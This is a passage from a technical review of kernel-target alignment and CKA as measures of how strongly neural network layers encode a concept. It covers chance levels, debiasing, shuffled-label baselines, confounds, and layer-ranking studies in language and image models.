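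An exclusive-or concept may also be easy to read within part of the data. Among long reviews, the concept is the same as sentiment, and layer A's linear score for it is 1. He and colleagues study this kind of dependence, in which two groups have equal averages overall but different averages among inputs that share another label. They show that it can remain after a procedure equalises the overall averages. Calculating the score separately for long and short reviews would reveal the dependence here, but the researcher has to know which property to divide the data by.

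Suppose a later layer keeps layer A's two neurons and adds a third that outputs their product. The third neuron is +1 for long positive and short negative reviews and −1 for the others, so it directly encodes the exclusive-or concept. The linear score rises from 0 to 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. The later layer has no new information about the reviews, because it calculates the product from layer A's output. The score rises only because the third neuron puts existing information into a form that a linear readout can use.

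## Choices and sampling effects that change the score

The population score assumes unlimited data, but a real calculation uses perhaps a few hundred inputs. It also requires choosing how to code the labels, which kernel and norm to use, and which position in the text to measure. The sample and each of these choices affect the score, and some affect one layer more than another, which can reverse the ranking of layers.

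### Centring and class balance

Suppose 90% of the labels are +1 and a layer gives every input the same nonzero activation. The layer carries no information about the labels. Every entry of its Gram matrix is the same positive number, so uncentred KTA equals the square of the average label, (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. Centring makes every activation zero and the score 0/0, so software should report it as undefined.

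Uncentred KTA can change with class sizes even when a layer separates the classes perfectly. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, all negative inputs have one activation, all positive inputs have its opposite, and the kernel is the dot product plus 1. Uncentred KTA is 0.71 when the classes are the same size and 0.91 when one class has 90% of the inputs. Centred KTA is 1 whatever the class sizes.

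In the comparison of real kernels, centring mattered most for the splice data. It raised the correlation between alignment and accuracy from 0.86 to 0.96 on the kinematics regression task, and by less than 0.02 on the other three data sets.

Class balance still affects the score after centring, because the population formula contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Layer Q from the earlier example has class averages 2 apart and noise of variance 1 in the same direction. A second layer, R, has the same class averages and no noise in that direction, but it has a nuisance dimension with variance 1.5. With classes of equal size, R scores 0.55 and Q scores 0.50. With 90% positive labels, R falls to 0.23 and Q to 0.26, so the order reverses. The simplest remedy is to sample the same number of inputs from each class.

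### Several classes and graded concepts

For a concept with $C$ classes, such as the topic of a news article, the simplest target kernel is 1 for two inputs of the same class and 0 for any other pair. Using −1 instead of 0 gives the same centred score, because the two kernels differ only by a constant and a factor of 2. With two classes, both give the same score as $yy^{\mathsf T}$.

Large classes dominate this kernel. Replacing the 1 with $1/n_c$, where $n_c$ is the number of inputs in the class, corrects for their size and gives the population score

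$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_B)}{\sqrt{C-1}\;\lVert S\rVert_F}$$

where $S_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, weighted by class share. A layer that separates ten topics along a single direction can score at most 1/√9 = 0.33. To score 1 with classes of equal size, it would need class averages that are all equally far apart. The kernel therefore penalises a layer that places football near rugby and far from banking. A researcher who regards that arrangement as part of the concept can give related classes an intermediate value in the target kernel.

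For a graded concept, such as a rating from one to five stars, $y$ can hold the grades themselves. Cortes and colleagues use $yy^{\mathsf T}$ this way for regression. After centring, the target similarity of two reviews is the product of their deviations from the average rating. If the average is three stars, two five-star reviews have a similarity of 4, a five-star and a one-star review have −4, and two three-star reviews have 0 despite their identical ratings. This target suits a concept that the layer represents as a position along a line. If the middle grades should form their own group, a Gaussian kernel on the grades is a better target.

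### Kernel width and matrix norm

The linear kernel is the usual choice. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) notes that Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with nonlinear kernels, and that almost all later work used linear CKA.

A Gaussian kernel has a width, or bandwidth, which sets the distance at which similarity falls off. KTA can depend heavily on this width, as in the exclusive-or example. The effect of a given width also depends on the layer's scale. A width of 1 is very large for a layer whose activations are typically 0.1 apart and very small for one where they are 100 apart. Researchers can account for these differences in scale by setting each layer's width to the same multiple of the median distance between its activations, and they can choose that multiple before seeing the scores.

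Gaussian kernels with narrow widths need more data to give a stable score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured CKA between models on ImageNet images and found that most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, while the version using a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.2 needed 30,000. These counts are for similarity between models, so a two-class concept may need fewer inputs, but narrow widths cause the same problem.

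The norm in the denominator is also a choice. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) considered three: the Frobenius norm, the operator norm (the largest eigenvalue) and the nuclear norm (the sum of the eigenvalues). They trained networks with outputs scaled down by a large factor. The loss in these networks stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops suddenly, and they measured whether the last layer's kernel aligned with the task during the plateau. The nuclear norm gave the best results. With the other two, KTA sometimes fell before the loss dropped, instead of rising.

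With the nuclear norm, the population score is the share of total variance that lies between the classes, with no factor for effective dimension. The table compares the three norms for a concept that accounts for 10% of the variance.

| Remaining 90% of the variance | Nuclear | Frobenius | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one direction | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Spread evenly over 100 directions | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

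This may explain the dip. If the concept's share rises from 10% to 15% while the effective dimension falls from 50 to 10, KTA with the nuclear norm rises, but KTA with the Frobenius norm falls from 0.71 to 0.47. The nuclear norm can also mislead. In a convolutional network, Atanasov and colleagues saw alignment fall after the loss had dropped, because the smaller eigenvalues grew and increased the nuclear norm faster than the numerator. They based their preference on which norm showed the expected rise and did not compare the norms with an independent measure of encoding.

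### The chance level

Shuffling the labels breaks any link between them and the activations. The average score over all shuffles is the chance level, which is above zero.

Write $K_c = HKH$ for the centred Gram matrix and $\tilde y = Hy$ for the centred labels. Over all shuffles, the average of $\tilde y_i^2$ is $\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2/n$. Because the centred labels sum to zero, the average of $\tilde y_i\tilde y_j$ for two different inputs is $-\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2/(n(n-1))$. The entries of $K_c$ also sum to zero, so those off the diagonal add up to $-\operatorname{tr}K_c$. The average numerator is therefore

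$$\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2\operatorname{tr}K_c\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\right) = \frac{\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2\operatorname{tr}K_c}{n-1}$$

and dividing by $\lVert K_c\rVert_F\lVert\tilde y\rVert^2$ gives

$$\text{chance level} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}K_c}{(n-1)\lVert K_c\rVert_F} = \frac{\sqrt{\hat D}}{n-1}$$

For all but very small samples, the chance level is about $\sqrt{\hat D}/n$, where $\hat D = (\operatorname{tr}K_c)^2/\lVert K_c\rVert_F^2$ is the effective dimension of the sample.

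With 200 inputs, the chance level is 0.05 for a layer with an effective dimension of 100 and 0.01 for a layer with an effective dimension of 4. A raw score of 0.05 is therefore no better than chance in the first layer but five times chance in the second, so raw scores from different layers are not directly comparable. With the nuclear norm, the chance level is $1/(n-1)$ in every layer, which is a practical reason to report that version too.

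The chance level is also proportional to the square root of the target's effective dimension, which is $C-1$ for $C$ equal-sized classes. Ten classes therefore have three times the chance level of two. A two-class label kernel has an effective dimension of 1, so its chance level never exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.071 for 200 inputs. In CKA between two networks, both matrices can have an effective dimension close to $n-1$, and the chance level then approaches 1.

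That limit is low, but so are many real scores. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, noise of variance 1 in each and class averages 4 apart, the population score was 0.06. For a sample of 200 inputs, the calculation is as follows:

- **Numerator.** The concept contributes 4, as in the population. Noise in the estimated class averages adds 4,096/200 = 20.5, for a total of 24.5.
- **Denominator.** The population value is 64. In the sample, noise raises it to about 296.
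- **Score.** 24.5/296 = 0.083.
- **Chance level.** The sample's effective dimension is about 190, which gives √190/199 = 0.069.

The layer scores about 0.08, compared with a chance level of 0.07, even though a probe could detect the concept almost perfectly. A layer of the same size that doesn't encode the concept at all would also have a sample score above 0.06. Subtracting the chance level leaves 0.013, which is far below the population score because noise still inflates the denominator.

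### Shuffled-label baselines

The formula for the chance level gives only the average of the shuffled scores. Judging whether a score could be an accident also requires their spread, which comes from running actual shuffles. Each shuffle takes little computation because $K_c$ and its norm stay the same and only the numerator changes.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a procedure for similarity between networks that carries over to a label kernel. They shuffle one side many times and calculate

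$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The shuffled scores also provide a threshold near the top of their distribution, for example at the 95th percentile. The calibrated score is 0 below this threshold and rises to 1 at the maximum.

In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0015. The score of 0.083 is almost nine standard deviations above chance, so the concept is easy to detect even though the gap between the score and chance is small. If the class averages were only 2 noise standard deviations apart, the score would be 0.073, a little over two standard deviations above chance. Calibration gives the score a reliable zero point but does not recover the population value of 0.06, since the calibrated score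 in the original example is only about 0.01.

Earlier studies, based partly on measures such as CKA without a baseline, reported that image and language models become more similar as they grow. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores against a baseline, that trend largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures, although agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

Reporting only the best layer inflates the score because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. This gives a deeper network an advantage even if none of its layers encodes the concept. Picking the best neurons on the same data used to compute the score inflates it for the same reason. To correct for the choice of layer, a researcher can apply each shuffle of the concept labels to all layers, record the highest score, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

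Shuffling the labels assumes that any label could have belonged to any input. If the data contain ten sentences from each document and all ten share a label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole documents, because shuffling them between single sentences would make the baseline too low.

### Removing the diagonal and debiasing

Most of the chance level comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which compares each input with itself. An input always has the same label as itself and a positive similarity to itself, so the diagonal entries raise the numerator whatever the labels are. In the 4,096-dimensional example, they account for about 84% of the chance level.

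Setting the diagonal of $K_c$ to zero removes nearly all of this bias and lowers the chance level in the example from 0.069 to about 0.002. A small amount remains because the centring step used the diagonal. A more exact method is the estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues developed, which starts from the uncentred matrices. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the activation and label Gram matrices after setting their diagonals to zero, it is

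$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

The debiased score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

The score with zeroed diagonals averages exactly zero over shuffled labels, so individual values can be negative. In the example, it would be close to the population score of 0.062, with a standard deviation of about 0.008 across samples of 200 inputs. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) also zeroes the diagonals to calculate CKA in small batches, without holding a whole data set's activations in memory.

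*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tests the correction on data that should show no similarity. It first compares a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features with others that have between 10 and 250,000 features. Standard CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The paper then compares two image classifiers with fMRI and MEG brain recordings from people who viewed the same images. Shuffling the recordings lowered standard CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data. For MEG, debiased CKA showed no similarity even in the correct order, so the similarity measured by standard CKA was entirely spurious.

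Debiased CKA is still a biased estimator. It uses an unbiased estimate of each HSIC term, but dividing by a square root introduces a new bias. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They study a squared distance between centred kernels that has one because it subtracts terms instead of dividing them. But this distance changes with the scale of the activations, so comparing layers would require normalising the activations first, which brings back a ratio.

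A different error appears when the researcher records only some of a layer's neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the debiased estimator is then too low on average. If all neurons have the same variance, the expected score is the true one multiplied by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (D-1)/Q}}$$

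where $D$ is the layer's effective dimension and $Q$ is the number of neurons in the sample. CKA has one such factor for each network, but the factor for a two-class label kernel is 1. With 50 neurons from a layer of effective dimension 100, the score would be 58% of its true value. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator that leaves out the products of a neuron with itself. This matters mostly in neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron. A researcher with access to a language model can avoid the problem by using the whole layer.

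### Large neurons, extreme inputs and shifts

Debiasing corrects for sampling, but the score still depends on the neurons' variances. In 16 dimensions, the same noise and class averages gave a population score of 0.63. Adding one neuron with variance 100 and no relation to the concept lowers it to 4/√10,040 = 0.04. Anyone comparing layers should therefore list the highest neuron variances and recalculate the score without those neurons.

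Another remedy is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. The score is then stable, at 0.20 without the extra neuron and 0.19 with it, but lower than 0.63 because standardising also removes the large variance of the neuron that encodes the concept. Standardising also makes the score depend on individual neurons, so rotating the activations would change it. Standardised and raw scores measure different things, so a ranking should not mix them.

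Extreme inputs cause similar problems. Davari and colleagues prove that linear CKA between the original activations and a shifted copy can fall to a small value when the activations for a subset of inputs, or even a single input, are moved far enough in one direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift, that layer's output stays the same, so a large change in CKA need not reflect any change in what the network does. They also report using optimisation to raise or lower CKA without noticeably changing the networks' behaviour.

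Their theorem concerns two sets of activations, but the same reasoning works for a label kernel. As the shift grows, the Gram matrix depends only on which inputs moved, and the score approaches the squared correlation between the label and membership of the shifted group. The consequences depend on the group:

- If one input moves and the classes are equal, the score approaches $1/(n-1)$, however well the layer encodes the concept.
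- If half of each class moves, the score approaches 0.
- If all positive inputs move and no negative ones do, the score approaches 1.

The last case is the most troubling for reading the score as a sign of use, because a layer can score near 1 through a shift that later layers don't use. Extreme inputs are easier to deal with, since researchers can find them by plotting the lengths of the centred activations and then check whether removing a few changes the ranking.

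### Token position and pooling

In a language model, the score also depends on whether the researcher uses the activation at one token or the average over several (pooling). To see how much this can matter, suppose each text in the same 16-dimensional example has 20 tokens and the noise is independent from token to token.

| Where the layer encodes the concept | Activation used | Population score |
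|---|---|---|
| At one token | That token | 0.63 |
| At one token | Average of all 20 | 0.05 |
| At all 20 tokens | Average of all 20 | 0.99 |

Averaging over tokens reduces the noise, but it also dilutes a concept that appears at only one position. Noise in real texts is not independent between tokens, so the actual score differences will be smaller than they would be with independent noise. Averaging can still change which of two layers scores higher if one encodes the concept at the last token and the other spreads it over the text.

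The choice of token position can also create a spurious score. If positive reviews tend to end with an exclamation mark and negative ones with a full stop, the last token's activation will differ between the classes because the tokens differ. Ending every text with the same words makes the final tokens identical. Averaging activations across tokens can also create a spurious score when the classes differ in length, because averages over long texts vary less.

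### Labels that follow another property

Neither shuffling nor debiasing helps if the labels correlate with a different property that the layer encodes. Suppose a layer encodes only whether a review is long or short, and length agrees with sentiment in 95% of a balanced sample, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Each neuron's covariance with sentiment is then 0.9 times its covariance with length, so the score for sentiment is 0.9² = 0.81 times the score for length. If the layer's only neuron outputs length, its score for sentiment is 0.81. Shuffled labels would score near zero because shuffling also removes their correlation with length, so the result would look highly significant.

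Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a linear probe can perform using only such correlations. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and buildings. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then collected false positives, which were images without the object that the probe had labelled as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate them from other images without the object. None of the second probe's training images contained the object.

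On new images, half of which contained the object, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes. The weights of the two probes for each object pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

The experiment shows that a probe can reach fairly high accuracy from related features alone. Guessing would give 50%, and the false positives may share real features of the object, such as the shape of a horse's legs, so the experiment does not show that 74 of the 81 percentage points are spurious. Related features can also raise KTA, although the researchers did not calculate it.

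The best remedy is to balance the data so that it contains equal numbers of long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative reviews. A layer that encodes only length then has a population score of zero for sentiment. If balancing is not possible, the researcher can shuffle labels only among reviews of similar length. The shuffled labels keep their correlation with length, so the baseline in the example rises to about 0.81 and the apparent effect disappears. Both methods require the researcher to know which property to control for.

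### A protocol for comparable scores

1. Choose the target kernel, activation kernel, norm and token position before calculating any scores, and keep them the same for all layers.
2. Use the same inputs for every layer. Balance the classes, and balance known confounding properties within each class.
3. Inspect the largest neuron variances and the longest centred activations. Apply any standardisation or exclusion to all layers, and report the scores without it too.
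4. Calculate the debiased score from the uncentred Gram matrix with its diagonal set to zero.
5. Shuffle the labels at least 999 times, using the same shuffles for all layers. Shuffle within groups if a confounding property remains unbalanced, and use the highest score from each shuffle to test a claim about the best layer.
6. Repeat the calculation on random halves of the inputs to see whether the order of the layers holds.
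7. Report the number of inputs, the chance level, the effective dimension and the share of variance between the classes next to each score, so that readers can tell whether two layers differ in the concept or in everything else.

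## Ranking layers by how strongly they encode a concept

To rank layers, researchers use labelled inputs to score each layer and plot the scores against depth. The curve peaks at the layer where the concept is most prominent relative to everything else the layer represents. A probe may read the concept most accurately at a different layer. Researchers have plotted such curves for image classifiers, using the classes that the networks learned to predict. The evidence for named concepts in language models comes from other measures, one of which is mathematically very close to KTA.

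### From labelled inputs to a curve

Suppose a researcher wants to rank the 32 layers of a language model by how strongly they encode sentiment, using 200 reviews, half of them positive. Running each review through the model once gives the activations of every layer, but the researcher has to decide where in each layer to record them. A transformer layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes on the output of the attention step, the output of the MLP and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Probes trained on the residual stream had the highest accuracy overall.

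The researcher then calculates the debiased score at each layer, using the same inputs, kernel and token position, and estimates its sampling error. For their probes, Diera and Scherp use the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new test set from the old one with replacement and recalculating the accuracy. The bootstrap works badly for KTA because it brings back most of the bias. A bootstrap sample of 200 reviews has on average 199 off-diagonal entries that compare a review with a copy of itself, almost as many as the 200 diagonal entries that debiasing removes.

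Random halves of the data avoid the problem because no review appears twice in the same half. For a statistic that behaves like an average, scores from random halves vary about as much as scores from the full data would vary across new samples of the same size, so their standard deviation can serve as the standard error of the full-data score. Near the chance level, this standard deviation overstates the error, which makes the ranking more conservative than necessary.

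Layers should be compared by their differences within each half, not by whether their error bars overlap. Suppose two layers score 0.075 and 0.062, each with a standard error of 0.008. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.013 would be only 1.1 standard errors. But both layers process the same reviews, so an unusual sample tends to move both scores in the same direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.0036, and the difference is 3.6 standard errors.

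A layer is tied with the highest-scoring one if the 95% interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. The result of the ranking is the whole set of tied layers. If a later experiment needs a single layer, the researcher can take the earliest in the set, provided they chose this rule before seeing the scores.

Diera and Scherp also summarise each curve by its centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy. This average can be misleading when the curve is nearly flat. In a 12-layer model where accuracy rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.8, the peak is at the last layer, but the centre of mass is at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The debiased score is less affected because its chance level is zero, so layers that do not encode the concept get almost no weight.

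Depth needs a definition because researchers number layers differently. Some count the token embeddings that enter the first layer as layer 0, and others give that number to the first layer's output. In a six-layer model, this choice can shift the reported position of a peak by nearly a fifth of the network's depth.

### Image classifiers and their own classes

The most thorough layer ranking by centred KTA is the experiment by Canatar and Pehlevan on CIFAR-10. They used a residual network, in which connections can carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Theirs had 11 convolutional layers. They trained 48 versions, covering every combination of these settings:

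- with or without the residual connections
- with or without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images
- with or without momentum in the optimiser
- a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.5
- a batch size of 512, 2,048 or 4,096

Each version trained for 5,000 epochs with a squared-error loss. Canatar and Pehlevan kept the 36 networks that reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images; their test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%. At ten layers in each network, they compared the linear kernel of the activations with a target kernel for the ten classes, separately for training and test images. They also compared each layer with the dot products of the raw images.

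Alignment with the classes rose with depth, from the first layer to the last, and this order was robust across the settings. Alignment with the raw images fell with depth. Similarity between images therefore shifted gradually across the layers from being based on pixels to being based on classes. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) also report label alignment by layer, but for tangent kernels, which compare gradients instead of activations.

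Canatar and Pehlevan then asked whether networks with higher alignment also classify new images better.

| Alignment with the classes | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer, training images | 0.528 |
| Last layer, test images | 0.850 |
| Average over layers, training images | 0.828 |
| Average over layers, test images | 0.920 |

These correlations are high, but they compare networks, each of which has only one test accuracy, so they do not show that the higher-scoring of two layers in the same network is better to probe. The 36 networks are also variants of a single design, so a few settings could account for much of the pattern. For instance, momentum had a correlation of 0.823 with alignment on test images but 0.448 with test accuracy, while augmentation had a correlation of 0.529 with alignment and 0.806 with test accuracy. Canatar and Pehlevan thought of averaging over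 layers after inspecting some of these networks, so the figure of 0.920 needs to be confirmed on new ones.

Canatar and Pehlevan found alignment close to 1 in the last two layers of a network whose test accuracy was only 75.2%. They measured alignment on the training images, which the network classified perfectly. Layer 9 had concentrated its variance in a few directions, less sharply than in the best network but enough for a high score. Alignment on training images can therefore reflect how well a network has fitted those images. When a network learned the concept from labels, researchers should calculate the score on inputs it has never seen.

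### Why another concept can have a different curve

Alignment with the training classes rises because making the classes more distinct in the last hidden layer lowers the loss. That layer feeds a linear readout that has to produce the class. Training does not directly strengthen the encoding of a concept the network wasn't trained to predict, and may even remove it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that in the last layer all images of a class have the same activation and the ten class averages are equally far apart. The ten-class target then scores 1. The distinction between animals and vehicles scores 0.33 because it is a single direction among nine of equal variance. Brightness scores 0 if bright photographs are equally common in every class. In the first layer, where activations still resemble pixels, brightness could score highest of the three. Across the network's layers, the score would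 then rise for the classes and fall for brightness. This is an inference from the formula, but it fits the decline that Canatar and Pehlevan measured in alignment with the raw images.

The last layers of a language model prepare its prediction of the next token. Sentiment helps predict the next word if a review breaks off after "Overall, the film was", but hardly helps if it breaks off in the middle of the director's name. The alignment with sentiment measured in these layers may therefore depend on how the text ends, even when the reviews are otherwise the same.

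### Depth profiles in language models

The broadest evidence on depth comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested the output of every layer as a numerical summary of a text. The tests covered 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and reranking. The models were Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and versions of LLM2Vec, which adapts language models for such tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2 and 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

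Most of the vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested improved up to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text, and was most accurate at an intermediate layer. They conclude that this kind of sequential prediction causes accuracy to peak at intermediate layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT also did better before its last layer, and it fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The layer with the best average score across 32 tasks also may not be the best layer for a single concept.

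Their measurements also give a reason to expect KTA to behave differently in the middle of a network. They track an entropy calculated from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. At order 2 and with centred activations, this entropy is the logarithm of the effective dimension. In Pythia, the entropy of the tokens within a text dips in the middle layers. If the effective dimension across texts also dips there, a concept that keeps the same share of the variance will have a lower KTA in the layers that do best on the embedding tasks. Whether it dips depends on the data, because variation between the tokens of one text is a different quantity from variation between texts.

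Diera and Scherp probed for relations between pairs of words. They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (dog and animal) and hyponyms (dog and beagle) from the WordNet database, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and placed each pair in three short sentences. Their probes had to identify each pair's group from activations averaged over all tokens. The models were Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with 6, 12 and 32 layers.

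In Llama, the accuracy for antonyms was 0.91 on average across layers and 0.98 at the best layer. For synonyms, the figures were 0.72 and 0.74. The centre of mass was near the middle for every relation and model, but the peaks had wide confidence intervals and no consistent order. The best layer was never more than 0.09 above the average, so the curves were fairly flat, and a curve that flat has its centre of mass near the middle whatever its exact shape. It is safer to conclude that many layers encode these relations about equally well.

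Input wording also affected the curve. When Diera and Scherp tested their Llama probes on a sentence template they had not used in training, the average accuracy across layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, while the best layer stayed accurate. A layer ranking from one template may therefore not hold for another.

The closest existing measure to KTA is the separation score that Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, calculated for seven concepts in 35 language models. Henry used pairs of texts that differ in a concept such as credibility or negation, and took activations at the final token. The separation is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes:

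$$g = \frac{\lVert d\rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} S_W}}$$

where $\operatorname{tr} S_W$ is the total within-class variance. For classes of equal size, the share of total variance that lies between the classes is then

$$\frac{g^2}{4+g^2}$$

This share is KTA with the nuclear norm. It rises whenever $g$ rises, so the two measures always rank layers in the same order. The link is an inference from the two formulas, but it means Henry's curves already in effect rank layers by a version of KTA for concepts that humans have named. The usual KTA score, which uses the Frobenius norm, can peak at a different layer because it also depends on the effective dimension.

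In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, the main peak for negation was at layer 13, or 27% of the way through. Temporal order peaked at layer 21, certainty and moral valence at 23, sentiment at 24 and causation at 25. Credibility peaked at layer 45, or 94% of the way through, with a separation of 1.17, which corresponds to a quarter of the variance. So even within one model, the middle layer would have been a good choice for only some concepts.

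Many curves had several peaks, and Henry counts an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. That count depends on a permissive threshold, which requires a peak to stand out by only 0.5% of the curve's maximum. Sampling error alone would be about 1% to 3% with 250 independent texts per class, a separation of 1 and noise spread evenly over 10 to 100 directions. Neighbouring layers share much of that error, so not every small peak is noise, but checking whether peaks recur in random halves of the texts would be a better test than a fixed threshold.

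It is also uncertain whether concepts peak in a similar order in different models. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that they tend to, with a median rank correlation of 0.473. The second version, from August, reports that this result did not reproduce and gives 0.05 for 29 base models. Defining the main peak as the tallest one, instead of the one with the highest composite score, raises the figure to 0.43. Because the result depends so much on how the main peak is defined, it is weak evidence for a general order.

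*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares the direction of the mean difference at the start and end of each region around a peak, for 17 concepts in 29 base models. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, whereas the estimation method would have given about 0.97 if the direction had not changed. The direction therefore changes substantially while the concept remains separable. KTA does not detect this change because rotating the activations does not affect the score. If five layers have tied KTA scores, a researcher cannot assume that one direction will work for all of them.

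The paper also compares directions taken just after a region with directions taken at its peak. Those taken after the region did better in 341 of 493 cases, but they beat directions from control layers of similar depth in only 263, which is close to chance. Henry concludes that the advantage comes from greater depth. One independent researcher wrote both papers and withdrew several earlier claims in the second versions, so other groups should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on the exact figures.

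### When the score and a probe agree

No published study appears to compare centred KTA with probe accuracy across the layers of a language model. The geometry of the score allows some predictions, but these are inferences, not experimental results.

The two rankings should agree when the variation within classes has the same shape and scale in every layer, and the layers differ mainly in the distance between the class averages. A larger distance then raises both the score and the accuracy of the best probe. The rankings should disagree when the variation within classes changes between layers. The following table gives four examples, in which any noise is normally distributed.

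| Difference between an earlier and a later layer | Score | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| The class averages move from 2 to 4 noise standard deviations apart | 0.50 → 0.80 | 84% → 97.7% |
| The later layer has 21 more directions of unrelated content | 0.50 → 0.20 | 100% → 100% |
| The later layer has three copies of the review-length neuron instead of one | 0.71 → 0.32 | 100% → 100% |
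| A new neuron carries only the noise of the first neuron | 0.50 → 0.38 | 84% → 100% |

The second example is likely to matter in language models, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose an early layer writes the concept into the stream and no later layer removes it. If later layers keep adding unrelated content of equal variance, the score peaks at the early layer and then falls steadily, even though a probe can read the concept equally well from there through the last layer.

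*Contravariance Theory (2026)* supports the third example by proving that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA close to zero between them, because linear CKA is sensitive to how features are scaled and duplicated. In the fourth example, the earlier case of two neurons that share noise, the two measures move in opposite directions.

Probe accuracy, by contrast, hardly distinguishes between layers when a concept is easy to classify. Even if accuracy is 98% or more at 20 layers, their alignment scores can still differ widely. The scores then rank the layers by how prominent the concept is, and the researcher should describe the result that way.

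In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) report both label alignment and probe accuracy at the last hidden layer over the course of training. Their kernel is the tangent kernel of the final layer's weights, which is effectively the linear kernel of the last hidden layer's activations. In one experiment, they trained a network on partly wrong labels, and its test accuracy fell temporarily before recovering. During the fall, probe accuracy levelled off while label alignment dropped. The two measures can therefore diverge in a real network, although this experiment compares points in training, not layers.

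Diera and Scherp made a related comparison at the embedding, middle and final layers. The average cosine similarity between words became nearly the same for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, but probes could still separate the relations. They conclude that similarity-based measures miss this information. The evidence is only suggestive for centred KTA, because they mention no centring. A component shared by all activations may have pushed the cosines towards 1, and the centred similarities might still follow the labels.

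### Ranking pretrained models

The same idea can rank whole models. A developer with labelled data for a new task can look for the pretrained network in which similarities between inputs best match similarities between labels. Bolya and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2021. It would avoid the need to train each candidate network on the task, just as KTA was originally meant to avoid the need to train a model with each candidate kernel.

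The correlations from Canatar and Pehlevan are encouraging for this use because they compare networks, but all 36 networks had been trained on the labels in question, which is usually not true of a pretrained model. Models also distribute their variance differently, so the one with the higher score may just have fewer strong nuisance directions. Comparing last layers would put most language models at a disadvantage against most vision transformers, given the profiles that Skean and colleagues found, while comparing each model's best layer favours models with more layers. If the developer intends to retrain the whole network, its current activations are only a rough guide to what it can learn.

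### Cost, stability and sensitivity

Computing the Gram matrices for 200 inputs and 32 layers with 4,096 entries each takes about 5 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A simple probe is also quick to train, so KTA saves little time for one concept. It saves more when the same inputs are used repeatedly, because the Gram matrices do not depend on the labels and a second concept needs only a new sum for each layer. A baseline of 999 label shuffles across 32 layers would require training almost 32,000 probes, while KTA needs only a new sum for each shuffle and layer.

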